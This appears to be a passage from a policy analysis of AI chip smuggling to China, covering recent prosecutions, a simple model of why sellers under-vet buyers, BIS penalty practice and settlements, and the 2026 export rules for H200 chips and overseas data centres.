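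Of the 130 servers, 74 reached Chinese buyers: 50 through Indonesia, eight through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 directly. They were worth nearly $40 million, according to a New York Times report carried by The Business Times. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that customs officers noticed irregularities in the last batch and stopped 56 servers on their way to a company in Japan. Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrest of two of its former employees. If so, the company deserves some credit too.

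Prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026, including the Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro's Taiwan branch. Eight face charges of breach of trust and forgery, and the ninth is accused in a related case about a distributor's money. Exporting the servers in violation of American rules is not itself a crime in Taiwan, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026). Two defendants have confessed. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four others, including Chang, whom they call the "key figure". Nvidia says it will work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations.

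### A rack in a loan filing

Bloomberg's journalists found the largest single machine, a GB300 rack at the Yangtze River Delta Project, without help from any seller or government. Bloomberg reported on the rack in November 2026. Racks of this type can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes how the journalists traced it. They took the serial number from the filing for Shanghai Shuoyao's 96-million-yuan loan and entered it in a public warranty database, which returned Gigabyte as the manufacturer and a model name that matched the rack.

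The rack could be traced only as far as Gigabyte, and its route to China is unknown. A filing is only a borrower's description of its property and could include a serial number copied from another machine, although a bank lending that much had good reason to check.

Other borrowers at the site made similar declarations. Shanghai Kezhan described a GB200 server, also built on Blackwell chips, to a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. It separately reported 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, which makes them much harder to trace. A third company pledged Super Micro and Dell servers with older restricted chips, and Bloomberg could not tell whether those had American approval.

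A seller can use the same method in reverse. Warranty databases already link serial numbers to models, and the manufacturer has the sales record that Bloomberg lacked. If BIS obtained that record for one rack found in Shanghai, it could trace the rack forward from its first buyer, instead of visiting warehouses in the hope of finding one with hardware missing.

### Who caught what

| Case | Sellers and server makers | Governments | Journalists |
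|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Lenovo accepted false end users | BIS stopped one shipment and, after a tip, detained another | Identified Lenovo and the Hong Kong buyer |
| Super Micro | August 2025 audit met replicas | FBI and BIS investigated; trial due in 2027 | – |
| Aperia | Dell stopped sales in the month of the arrests | Singapore police brought charges | Traced 22 servers to Shanghai |
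| Taiwan | Nvidia and Super Micro approved the order; Super Micro later cooperated | Customs stopped 56 of 130 servers | Reported the smugglers' messages |
| Shanghai rack | Gigabyte declined to name the buyer | No public finding | Traced the rack to Gigabyte |
| Thai orders, 2023–24 | Server seller and chip maker questioned the buyer, and the sales failed | US prosecutors brought charges in 2026 | – |

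The table probably makes vetting look worse than it is, because companies have little reason to announce orders they refused and prosecutors seldom hear of them. The Thai orders are an exception, known because of a complaint described in the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring*.

In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, an American acting for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing restricted chips, for about $170 million from a California hardware firm. He certified that the servers were not going to China, and by January 2024 he had paid more than $20 million. While discussing a compliance review, he asked the seller to copy two associates into the emails. The seller replied that one associate's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai firm was included. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify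 the Thai end user, and the sale did not go through.

In this case, two companies kept asking questions despite a certificate and a large deposit. They also had some luck, since the buyer himself introduced the Chinese connection. A refusal does not stop a buyer from trying again. In April 2024 English allegedly tried to order another 500 servers from the same seller in the name of a different Thai company, and that sale failed too. English and his two alleged associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, were not charged until March 2026 and are presumed innocent.

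Nobody can calculate from the prosecutions what share of bad orders sellers catch, because the record leaves out orders that sellers quietly refused and diversions nobody has noticed. It does show which checks failed. In Texas and Singapore, sellers relied on what customers told them. Super Micro's auditors and the Taiwanese procedure went further, but the alleged schemes had help from inside the companies.

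### How many chips, and what Nvidia said

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued that the machines were too big to hide, and told reporters in Taipei that a Blackwell system weighed nearly two tonnes. Their size did not deter one of the defendants in Taiwan, who wrote, "Please ask the driver to prepare a forklift, electric preferred," in a message that The New York Times found in the indictment.

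Some evidence was already public when Huang spoke. Singapore had charged three men that February over false statements about where servers would go, though the charges did not establish that any had reached China. The American investigations were still confidential, so Huang may not have known about the Atlanta shipment or the New Jersey warehouse. But his claim went much further than saying Nvidia had found nothing, and he had abandoned it by the time he testified to the Senate.

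Bloomberg reports that American officials believe the trade is worth billions of dollars, but it gives no chip count or method for the figure. The criminal cases suggest a rough minimum of 9,000 to 26,000 chips. Prosecutors and investigators put the goods that reached China at $510 million or more in the Super Micro case, about $50 million in Gatekeeper and nearly $40 million in Taiwan, or about $600 million together. The higher chip count uses the roughly $22,900 per chip that Hsu agreed to pay. The lower count uses the price of the Taiwanese servers, which cost about $540,000 each, or $67,600 per chip if each held eight.

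The lower figure is probably more accurate, since Super Micro sold complete servers, which cost more per chip than the bare boards Hsu bought. If all $2.5 billion of the servers in the Super Micro case went to China, which prosecutors have not alleged, the same method gives between 38,000 and 113,000. Both ranges cover only discovered schemes and leave out the $390 million of transactions in Singapore, because the police have not said how many of those servers went to China.

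The Wire China quotes Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, as saying that smuggling schemes the size of Gatekeeper are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that frontier training needs. He thought they could still supply research institutes or military users that run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia disputes the military use and says China has more than enough domestic chips for it. It also argues that data centres built from smuggled products make no technical or economic sense, partly because it refuses to repair or support restricted hardware. The lenders in Shanghai, however, evidently thought such machines were valuable enough to secure a loan.

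## Why do companies check less than the rules assume?

In the Texas and Taiwan cases, a cheap check would have exposed the buyer. Simple arithmetic suggests that the threat of a penalty often gives sellers too little reason to check, although the export rules assume it gives them enough.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a seller earns a profit of m on each chip, and a share q of its buyers are diverters. Checking a buyer costs c and always exposes a diverter, whom the seller then turns away. If the seller doesn't check and a buyer diverts chips, the government fines the seller F with probability p.

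A seller that never checks expects to earn m − q·p·F per buyer. A seller that checks everyone expects (1 − q)·m − c, because it pays for every check and gives up its sales to diverters. Checking is therefore more profitable only if:

q·p·F > c + q·m

A company deciding how much to check compares the punishment that checking avoids with the cost of the checks plus the profit on the sales it would lose.

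Suppose, for illustration, that m = $20,000, F = $60,000, c = $100 and q = 1 per cent. The left side is then 0.01 × p × 60,000 = 600p and the right side is 100 + 200 = 300, so p must exceed one half. If the government punishes a seller for fewer than half of the diversions the seller could have stopped, the seller makes more money by not checking.

Dividing both sides by q·F gives p > m/F + c/(q·F), or one third plus one sixth. The one third would remain even if checks were free, because the seller loses $20,000 in profit on every diverter it turns away. The one sixth comes from having to check 100 buyers, which costs $10,000, to find one diverter.

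The result changes a great deal with the numbers:

| Change to the example | Chance of punishment needed before checking pays |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Checks are free | 33% |
| Each check costs $400 | 100% |
| 10% of buyers divert | 35% |
| 0.25% of buyers divert | 100% |
| Profit is $5,000 per chip | 25% |
| Punishment costs $30,000 | 100% |
| Punishment costs $300,000 | 10% |
| Checks expose only half of the diverters | 67% |
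| An honest buyer is waiting for every refused chip | 17% |

At 100 per cent, the seller only breaks even when punishment is certain.

The last row shows the best objection to the model. When chips are scarce, a seller loses nothing by refusing a suspicious customer, so checking is worthwhile even if the risk of punishment is much lower. This is true for the company as a whole, but a salesperson whose commission depends on the refused order still loses money.

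Companies have even less reason to check because diverters lie. A $100 check will miss some of them, as Lenovo's did in Texas. Chip designers are also far from the buyers they most need to check. Huang told senators that the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", The Korea Times reported. Nvidia would have to spend more to investigate a buyer three sales away, and would find out less.

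Nobody knows the true value of q, the share of chips that are smuggled. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted six news outlets with evidence of large-scale smuggling. Together, their evidence pointed to tens to hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips in 2024. Assuming, as a round number, that Nvidia sold three million accelerators that year, 30,000 to 300,000 smuggled chips would put q between 1 and 10 per cent.

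The chance that the seller itself is punished, p, looks small so far. The Commerce and Justice Departments counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Business Today. In the cases described above, prosecutors have charged buyers, brokers and individual employees, but not Nvidia, Lenovo, Dell or Super Micro. Some of those companies may have done nothing wrong, and investigations continue. Punishment also comes late. If a case takes four and a half years and the seller discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year, the required chance of punishment in the example rises from 50 to 77 per cent.

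### How BIS sets a penalty

BIS calculates F using its published *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*. The calculation starts from a base amount, which depends on the value of the sale, whether the case is "egregious" (particularly serious) and whether the company reported itself.

| | Company disclosed the violation | BIS learned of it another way |
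|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to half the value of the sale | Up to the full value of the sale |
| Egregious case | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

In 2024, the legal maximum fine for each violation was $364,992 or twice the value of the sale, whichever was greater, so twice the value applied to any order worth more than about $182,500. BIS adjusts the base amount of a fine up or down for factors such as wilfulness, harm to national security, senior managers' involvement, and the quality of the company's compliance programme. It can also close a case with a warning letter, or require training instead of a fine.

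If a chip sells for $30,000 as part of a large order, the maximum civil fine is $60,000 per chip. The example above used that maximum, which is for egregious cases that the company did not disclose. In an ordinary undisclosed case, the base amount of the fine is at most $30,000 per chip, so checking breaks even for the seller only if punishment is certain.

BIS bases its penalties on the sale price, so they deter less for AI chips, which have higher profit margins than most goods. Bosch, a German manufacturer, earned about $11.4 million before tax on $72.4 million of illegal sales to the Chinese company Huawei, a margin of 16 per cent. It was fined half the sales value, more than three times its profit. On a $30,000 chip that earns the seller $20,000, the same fine would be $15,000, leaving the seller a quarter of its profit.

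### Reporting one's own violation

Voluntary self-disclosure is meant to reveal violations that BIS would otherwise never find. A company writes to BIS to explain what happened and hands over its records, and in return BIS halves the base penalty. Since the rule in BIS (2024) took effect in September 2024, the guidance has also treated a company's deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation it has uncovered as an aggravating factor.

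A company that discovers an ordinary violation involving the $30,000 chip faces a fine of at most $15,000 if it discloses, and up to $30,000 if it stays silent and BIS finds out. At those limits, disclosure is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery exceeds one half. If BIS responded to the concealment by raising the fine to the legal maximum, that threshold would fall to one quarter. Disclosing a small violation carries little risk, because BIS often closes such cases without a fine.

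More lenient treatment of companies that report themselves does not seem to have produced many more reports at first. In June 2022 BIS began to resolve most minor disclosures within 60 days, and Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy* reported that BIS then saw no material change in their number. A disclosure can also end in a fine. Exyte, a German builder of chip factories, reported itself and still paid $1.5 million. The case could be cited for or against disclosure. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) compares the fine with a maximum of more than $5 million and treats the case as an argument for disclosure. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke puts Exyte in a small group of self-reported cases in which BIS imposed a penalty, after its officials had stressed that this would be unusual.

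Criminal cases follow a separate policy. In March 2026 the Justice Department issued its first department-wide policy on corporate self-disclosure. It replaced the National Security Division's own policy, which had offered less leniency because the division regarded export offences as uniquely serious (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026, *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*). Under the old policy, a company that reported itself could normally expect an agreement not to prosecute, with terms attached. It can now expect the department to decline the case outright (Abrams, 2026, *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*). The company must also cooperate fully, fix the problem and give up its profits, and there must be no aggravating circumstances.

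Bosch was the first company to benefit from the Justice Department's Corporate Enforcement Policy in a national security case. Between 2020 and 2024, two of its subsidiaries sold Huawei sensors and software that the foreign direct product rule covered. The department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* states that Bosch's compliance staff were "ill-equipped" to explain the rule, and that the company missed several warnings from other firms. Bosch reported the sales to the department, which declined to prosecute. In the civil case, BIS (2026) set a penalty of $36.2 million, exactly half the value of the sales. BIS then subtracted the $3.6 million that Bosch paid the Justice Department, so the criminal side of the case did not increase the total Bosch had to pay.

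The discount for disclosure rewards a company for reporting what it knows, but gives it little reason to look for problems it doesn't know about. For example, a seller that never visits a customer's warehouse has nothing to disclose about what happens there.

### What companies have paid

BIS's biggest settlements with technology companies concern hard disks, design software, sensors and factory equipment. None of them concerns AI chips.

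| Company | Year | Value of the sales | Amount paid | Paid as a share of sales | Reported itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 2023 | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% | No |
| Cadence | 2025 | $45.3 million | Over $140 million | Over 300% | No |
| Applied Materials | 2026 | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 200% | No |
| Exyte | 2026 | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 54% | Yes |
| Bosch | 2026 | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% | Yes |

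In *Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?*, Long (2026) contrasts the fines of Seagate and Applied Materials with the fines of $1 million or less paid by two companies that reported themselves. Long warns, however, that the companies' conduct differed in severity. Bosch settled after Long made this comparison and paid far more than either of the two smaller amounts. Five or six cases are too few to separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of what each company did.

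Seagate's fine is still the largest BIS has imposed, according to Manufacturing Dive. Seagate shipped hard disks to Huawei after the foreign direct product rule changed in 2020, maintaining that the rule did not cover its drives. Its two main rivals stopped selling to Huawei, and Seagate took over their business. BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales. But BIS had to discover the violation and prove its reading of the rule, so a company deciding in advance whether to make such sales would have seen a good chance of keeping the profit.

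Cadence is a Californian maker of chip-design software. In February 2015, on the day BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List, a Cadence compliance officer emailed staff to say that sales to the university now needed a licence. The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes how employees in China kept selling to the university under another name. The head of sales there told colleagues to use the real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". The sales staff earned commissions and had quotas to meet. Cadence did not report itself, and it pleaded guilty. Its criminal fine was 20 per cent below the maximum because it had partially cooperated.

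Applied Materials makes the machines that chip factories use. In September 2020, BIS sent it an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for certain sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The next day, a manager told employees to "go into hyper drive" on a plan to finish SMIC's machines in South Korea, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026). The company's trade compliance group had concluded that doing enough work in Korea would make the machines count as foreign. It built an automatic block on shipments to SMIC, then manually overrode it for each shipment that passed its checklist. The test on the checklist came from customs law and is not in the EAR.

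According to BIS's order, Applied Materials was in a hurry because it stood to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in sales of these machines, and a manager warned that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door". The fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the sales in question. It equalled about 1 per cent of the company's 2022 revenue and came more than five years after the first attempted shipment. BIS (2026) says the staff and executives responsible no longer work there, and Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) says the Justice Department closed its inquiry without action.

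The Commerce Department says its fines have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration. That figure depends on the period chosen, because Seagate's record fine dates from 2023. In most of the cases that led to fines, the seller knew who its customer was. Buyers of smuggled AI chips hide behind other companies, so BIS would find it harder to prove what the seller knew.

### The price of knowing

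The model treats punishment as a single fine, but sellers have other reasons to be careful. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren quotes Nvidia's warning to investors that violations could bring "criminal sanctions against us, our officers, or our employees". A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves. BIS can also bar a company from exporting altogether. It imposed a three-year ban on Applied Materials, which earns about 90 per cent of its revenue abroad, but suspended the ban as long as the company pays its fine and completes two internal audits. BIS would probably hesitate to activate the ban because it would badly damage a leading American supplier.

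The effect of reputation is harder to judge. Nvidia has faced a hostile Senate hearing and closed-door questioning by House committees over Megaspeed. Huang's eleven-day resignation followed the same scandal, though his affair had much to do with it. Business partners seem less concerned. Warren noted in her letter that Nvidia still listed Super Micro as a partner after the March 2026 indictment, and that Super Micro told investors it was expanding the relationship.

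The threat of stricter rules also gives small resellers little reason to check more carefully. Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add controls on chip exports. A new law would bind every seller, so a small reseller that checks carefully pays the full cost of its checks but gets little of the benefit of avoiding the law. Nvidia, as the largest seller, would gain the most from avoiding new rules, but it can also try to avoid them by lobbying.

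The knowledge standard creates the most awkward incentive. Suppose a buyer is in fact a diverter, and use the same illustrative profit of $20,000 and punishment of $60,000. Assume that the government punishes 10 per cent of sellers that never asked, and 60 per cent of those that saw a red flag and shipped anyway:

- **Never ask:** the seller expects 20,000 − 0.1 × 60,000 = $14,000.
- **Ask, then refuse:** the seller earns nothing.
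- **Ask, then ship:** the seller expects 20,000 − 0.6 × 60,000 = −$16,000.

Asking helps the government but costs the seller $14,000. The seller does better by asking and refusing only when the risk of punishment for not asking exceeds one third.

In its guidance, BIS tries to close this gap by treating "reason to know" as a form of awareness and considering whether a company organised its business to keep managers ignorant. However, it treats a firm's silence about a violation as an aggravating factor only if the firm has "identified" that violation. BIS can act against some foreign companies without proving knowledge. In its May 2025 guidance, which Arnold & Porter summarised, it warned that it might put foreign firms on the Entity List for supporting certain Chinese AI training even if they had broken no rule. It has no comparable option against an American chip designer.

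The outcome of a company's case can therefore depend on what it knew, which explains a current dispute in Congress. Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know about diversion at Megaspeed. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the government had told the company.

### Three dozen people

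About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on its global trade compliance team, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times. The investigation also found that since 2022 Nvidia had spent more on lobbying in Washington, where it argued for permission to sell to China, than on expanding the team. The comparison is based on lobbying records, job listings and LinkedIn profiles.

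The comparison leaves out the existing team's salaries, outside lawyers and the engineers who build tracking software, and LinkedIn can miss people. The sums are also small. Nvidia spent $500,000 on lobbying in 2023, according to OpenSecrets data reported by Fortune. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, put Nvidia's in-house lobbying for 2025 at $3.46 million, and the profit on 173 chips in the example would cover that. Nvidia could easily have afforded both lobbying and a larger compliance team, so lobbying did not take money from compliance. The company evidently saw little return in a larger team.

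Staff numbers are an imperfect measure of compliance. Applied Materials had a compliance programme and had applied for more than 1,100 licences when its specialists adopted the wrong test. Cadence's officer was right, but the sales staff went around the compliance department. A larger team at Nvidia would also have needed the authority to stop sales, which the company's treatment of Megaspeed suggests the existing team lacked. In July 2025, the month after the "no sell" listing, an internal travel schedule listed a dinner in Beijing for Jensen Huang with Megaspeed and an hour with Alice Huang two days later. The New York Times could not establish whether either meeting took place.

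Huang told the Senate that Nvidia invests "so significantly" in trade compliance and has a global team that evaluates sales and looks for red flags. He also explained that he had concentrated on engineering and, until recently, "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. That is plausible, since a company can underinvest in checks because nobody senior is thinking about them, and the effect on diversion is the same as if it had done so deliberately.

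Daniel Newman, who runs the technology analysis firm Futurum Group, told The New York Times that Nvidia made its best efforts "in an industry where checking the box was sufficient", while Washington kept changing which chips it restricted. He thinks regulators must say exactly what they want.

Newman has a point about the rules, because BIS left exporters unsure for a year about sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Applied Materials (2026) also attributed its violations to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations. BIS accepted in its order that the company had misunderstood them but still imposed the maximum fine, so an honest mistake about the law is a weak defence.

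In the smuggling cases, though, the law was mostly clear. Everyone involved knew that H100s could not go to Shenzhen without a licence. The sellers lacked facts about their customers, which clearer rules would not have supplied. If every seller only ticks boxes, a seller that does more will lose orders to the others. The industry norm therefore explains why sellers check so little, but it doesn't excuse them, because it reflects what competition allowed, whether or not that was adequate.

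The Justice Department has raised its expectations. In March 2026 it described companies and their employees as "at the forefront" of protecting national security. Arnold & Porter's *From Compliance Department to Counterintelligence Function* (2026) interprets this as an assignment rather than a compliment.

### Paying employees to report

Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed another way to raise the risk of punishment. Their Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in April 2025, would have BIS pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. It would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation. The Securities and Exchange Commission runs a similar programme for financial fraud.

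In the model, the bill would raise p without more inspectors, especially where a company's staff know something that its compliance department does not. Under the bill, someone at Cadence who reported the email about Chinese characters could have earned millions. On a fine the size of Applied Materials', the reward would be $25 million to $76 million. A manager who prefers not to ask would also have to worry that colleagues who already know might report it.

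The whistleblower scheme would help less in a case like the one in Texas, where prosecutors do not allege that a Lenovo insider was involved. Rewards also depend on collecting a fine, which is difficult when the guilty company is a shell with no money. Whistleblowers in Taipei or Singapore would be harder to protect, since their employer may be a local firm and American courts have little power there.

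### When other industries policed themselves

Environmental regulation provides better evidence on self-policing than the few export cases. The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak killed thousands in Bhopal, India. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution, but in the programme's early years no outside inspector checked whether they did, and the association had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

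Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 1987 and 1996. They compared members with other chemical companies of similar size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. Members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. Because companies chose whether to join, the study cannot show that membership caused the slower progress, but it gives no support to the idea that a promise without sanctions changes behaviour.

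*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examines when such promises do work. Short and Toffel followed American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to policing themselves under an EPA policy that, like BIS's, reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. These plants were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

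Both results fit the chip trade. Nvidia announced its compliance chief, board committee and tracking requirement in November 2026, while its customer was under criminal investigation and questioning by Congress was approaching. The plants Short and Toffel studied were less likely to keep their word under this kind of pressure. John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, called the new compliance post "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive" (quoted in Singh, *Nvidia is hiring compliance team as Huang prepares to face US lawmakers*).

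The comparison has limits, because a factory stays where it is and its emissions can be measured, while a chip can be shipped abroad. The polluting plants also had no customers trying to deceive them, so a sincere chip seller may fail where a sincere factory manager would succeed. Nvidia's tracking requirement, unlike a code of conduct, would also produce data that officials could check. The finding about close surveillance probably applies best to chips, because it concerns what managers expect the regulator to see. American inspectors could enter a plant in Ohio under American law, whereas BIS needs the host government's help to enter a data centre in Johor.

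## Which checks did the rules of 2026 make compulsory?

In 2026 BIS issued two rules that turned several voluntary checks into legal duties, giving the agency more to review. The January rule sets conditions for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The November rule covers anyone who supplies advanced chips to data centres abroad and tightens the checks that chip factories make on their customers.

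### The conditions for selling an H200 to China

The January rule offers case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if Americans could already buy them when BIS published the rule. BIS set these limits to fit two existing products, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is well within them, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919 in National Law Review's table, which is 81 below the limit.

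The applicant must certify nine things, including that the exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. To check this, BIS would have to know what a foundry would have produced without the Chinese orders, which only the designer and the foundry can estimate. The certification is awkward for Nvidia because TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips on closely related processes.

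The applicant must also show that China and Macau will receive no more than half of the TPP that American customers have received in the same chip since it went on sale. Every H200 has the same TPP, so for a single model the rule caps the number of chips. If Americans have bought one million H200s, China and Macau may receive up to 500,000, or a third of the combined total. The cap would have excluded a chip like the H800, which Nvidia made for China, because it had no American sales. BIS relies on the applicant to count American sales, and Nvidia in turn relies on its server makers' records.

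Applicants must also certify that the chips will not go to a military user and that nobody on the Entity List will use them remotely. Because BIS added Alibaba's subsidiary Apex to the Entity List in November, a company applying to sell H200s to Alibaba would have to certify that Apex cannot log in to them.

The buyer must describe its know-your-customer procedures, and the applicant must describe the buyer's physical security. The applicant must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that neither the buyer nor its users will pass model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to anyone not named in the application without BIS's agreement.

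BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. For a data centre in China, the most direct method is an end-use check, which needs Beijing's cooperation. BIS forecast 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. An exporter may be able to fill in a form in that time, but could not investigate a Chinese cloud company's customers.

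### What the laboratory can verify

The January rule gives case-by-case review only to exports that leave from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to ship the chips to the United States first. The detour allows a laboratory to test them, creates an entry in the Automated Export System, and lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not hold a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export except its fee. It confirms that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of links to other chips do not exceed the figures in the application. This stops a company from shipping a faster chip under an H200 licence.

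Every shipment needs this review, but the laboratory may test a sample that it chooses. The rule does not set the sample's size, which strongly affects the chance of detecting a substitution. If 1 per cent of a large batch has been replaced with faster chips, a random sample of n chips will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10 per cent for 10 chips, 63 per cent for 100 and 95 per cent for 300.

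BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) describes the testing as a check of "performance and security", but the rule requires the laboratory to confirm only technical capabilities. The laboratory does not check the buyer, follow the chips to China or find out who uses them there.

A laboratory would easily have identified the relabelled chips in Operation Gatekeeper, but the network had no licence, so no rule required its chips to be sent to one.

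BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they name another. This gives BIS some control over the laboratories that exporters select and pay.

### How many H200s China has received

Almost no Nvidia H200 chips reached China in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *China has not yet received any Nvidia H200 chips, US official says* reports that David Peters, BIS's enforcement chief, told a House committee on 24 February that, as far as he understood, "none so far" had been sold. Reuters attributed the delay to the guardrails in the licensing process. On 14 July Kessler told Congress of "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

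In August China admitted the first H200 deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia gave its first substantial figure on 17 November. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and that it was no longer shipping them. The Hopper generation includes the H200 and the weaker H20. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*.

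If all of the $2.4 billion was for H200s at $22,900 to $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000 to 105,000 of them in that quarter. Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Even at the lower price, the chips in storage would cost $13.7 billion, nearly six times the sales that Kress reported. Perhaps the buyers had not yet paid for most of them, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

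The EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any H200s stored there have already been exported. But the licence conditions describe security at the buyer's data centre, which these chips have not reached.

The conditions on customers may have held up sales in the spring, but by the autumn Beijing was the larger obstacle. Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise said that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). It is therefore too early to judge whether the certifications would catch a dishonest buyer.

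### What replaced the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule, drafted by the Treasury and the National Security Council, took effect on 19 November and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The older rule would have sorted countries into tiers, controlled the export of some model weights and required licences almost everywhere, though a customer could have bought chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without one. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so a server built abroad around an American-controlled chip is still subject to the EAR.

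As the law-firm analysis in National Law Review explains, the rescission also ended the "Data Center Validated End User" programme and the operators' duty under it to keep inventory logs. The general validated end user programme remains in place. The new licences may carry similar conditions, but the rule sets no inventory requirement to replace the old one.

In place of the tiers, BIS created a control on remote access that applies in every foreign country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the individual chips' TPPs. National Law Review converted the threshold into hardware:

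| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At the H100's exact TPP of 15,824, it takes 759 chips to reach the threshold, which is low. Those chips fill 95 servers, which draw about one megawatt at full power, whereas BIS's guidance of May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. As chips get faster, fewer of them will be needed to reach the threshold, unless BIS raises it.

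The rule adds up the computing power across "linked data centres", so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips between buildings. Linked data centres are sites on a physical or digital network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not clearly settle whether a data centre operator must add together the computing power it rents to different customers. For example, an operator that rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies provides about 4.7 million TPP to each, but 14.2 million in total.

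Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the control also covers customers outside embargoed countries if they train or help to train models for a company from an embargoed country, or provide models to one. A Singapore firm that rents 1,000 H100s and supplies a model to a Shanghai retailer could therefore bring the data centre it uses within the rule.

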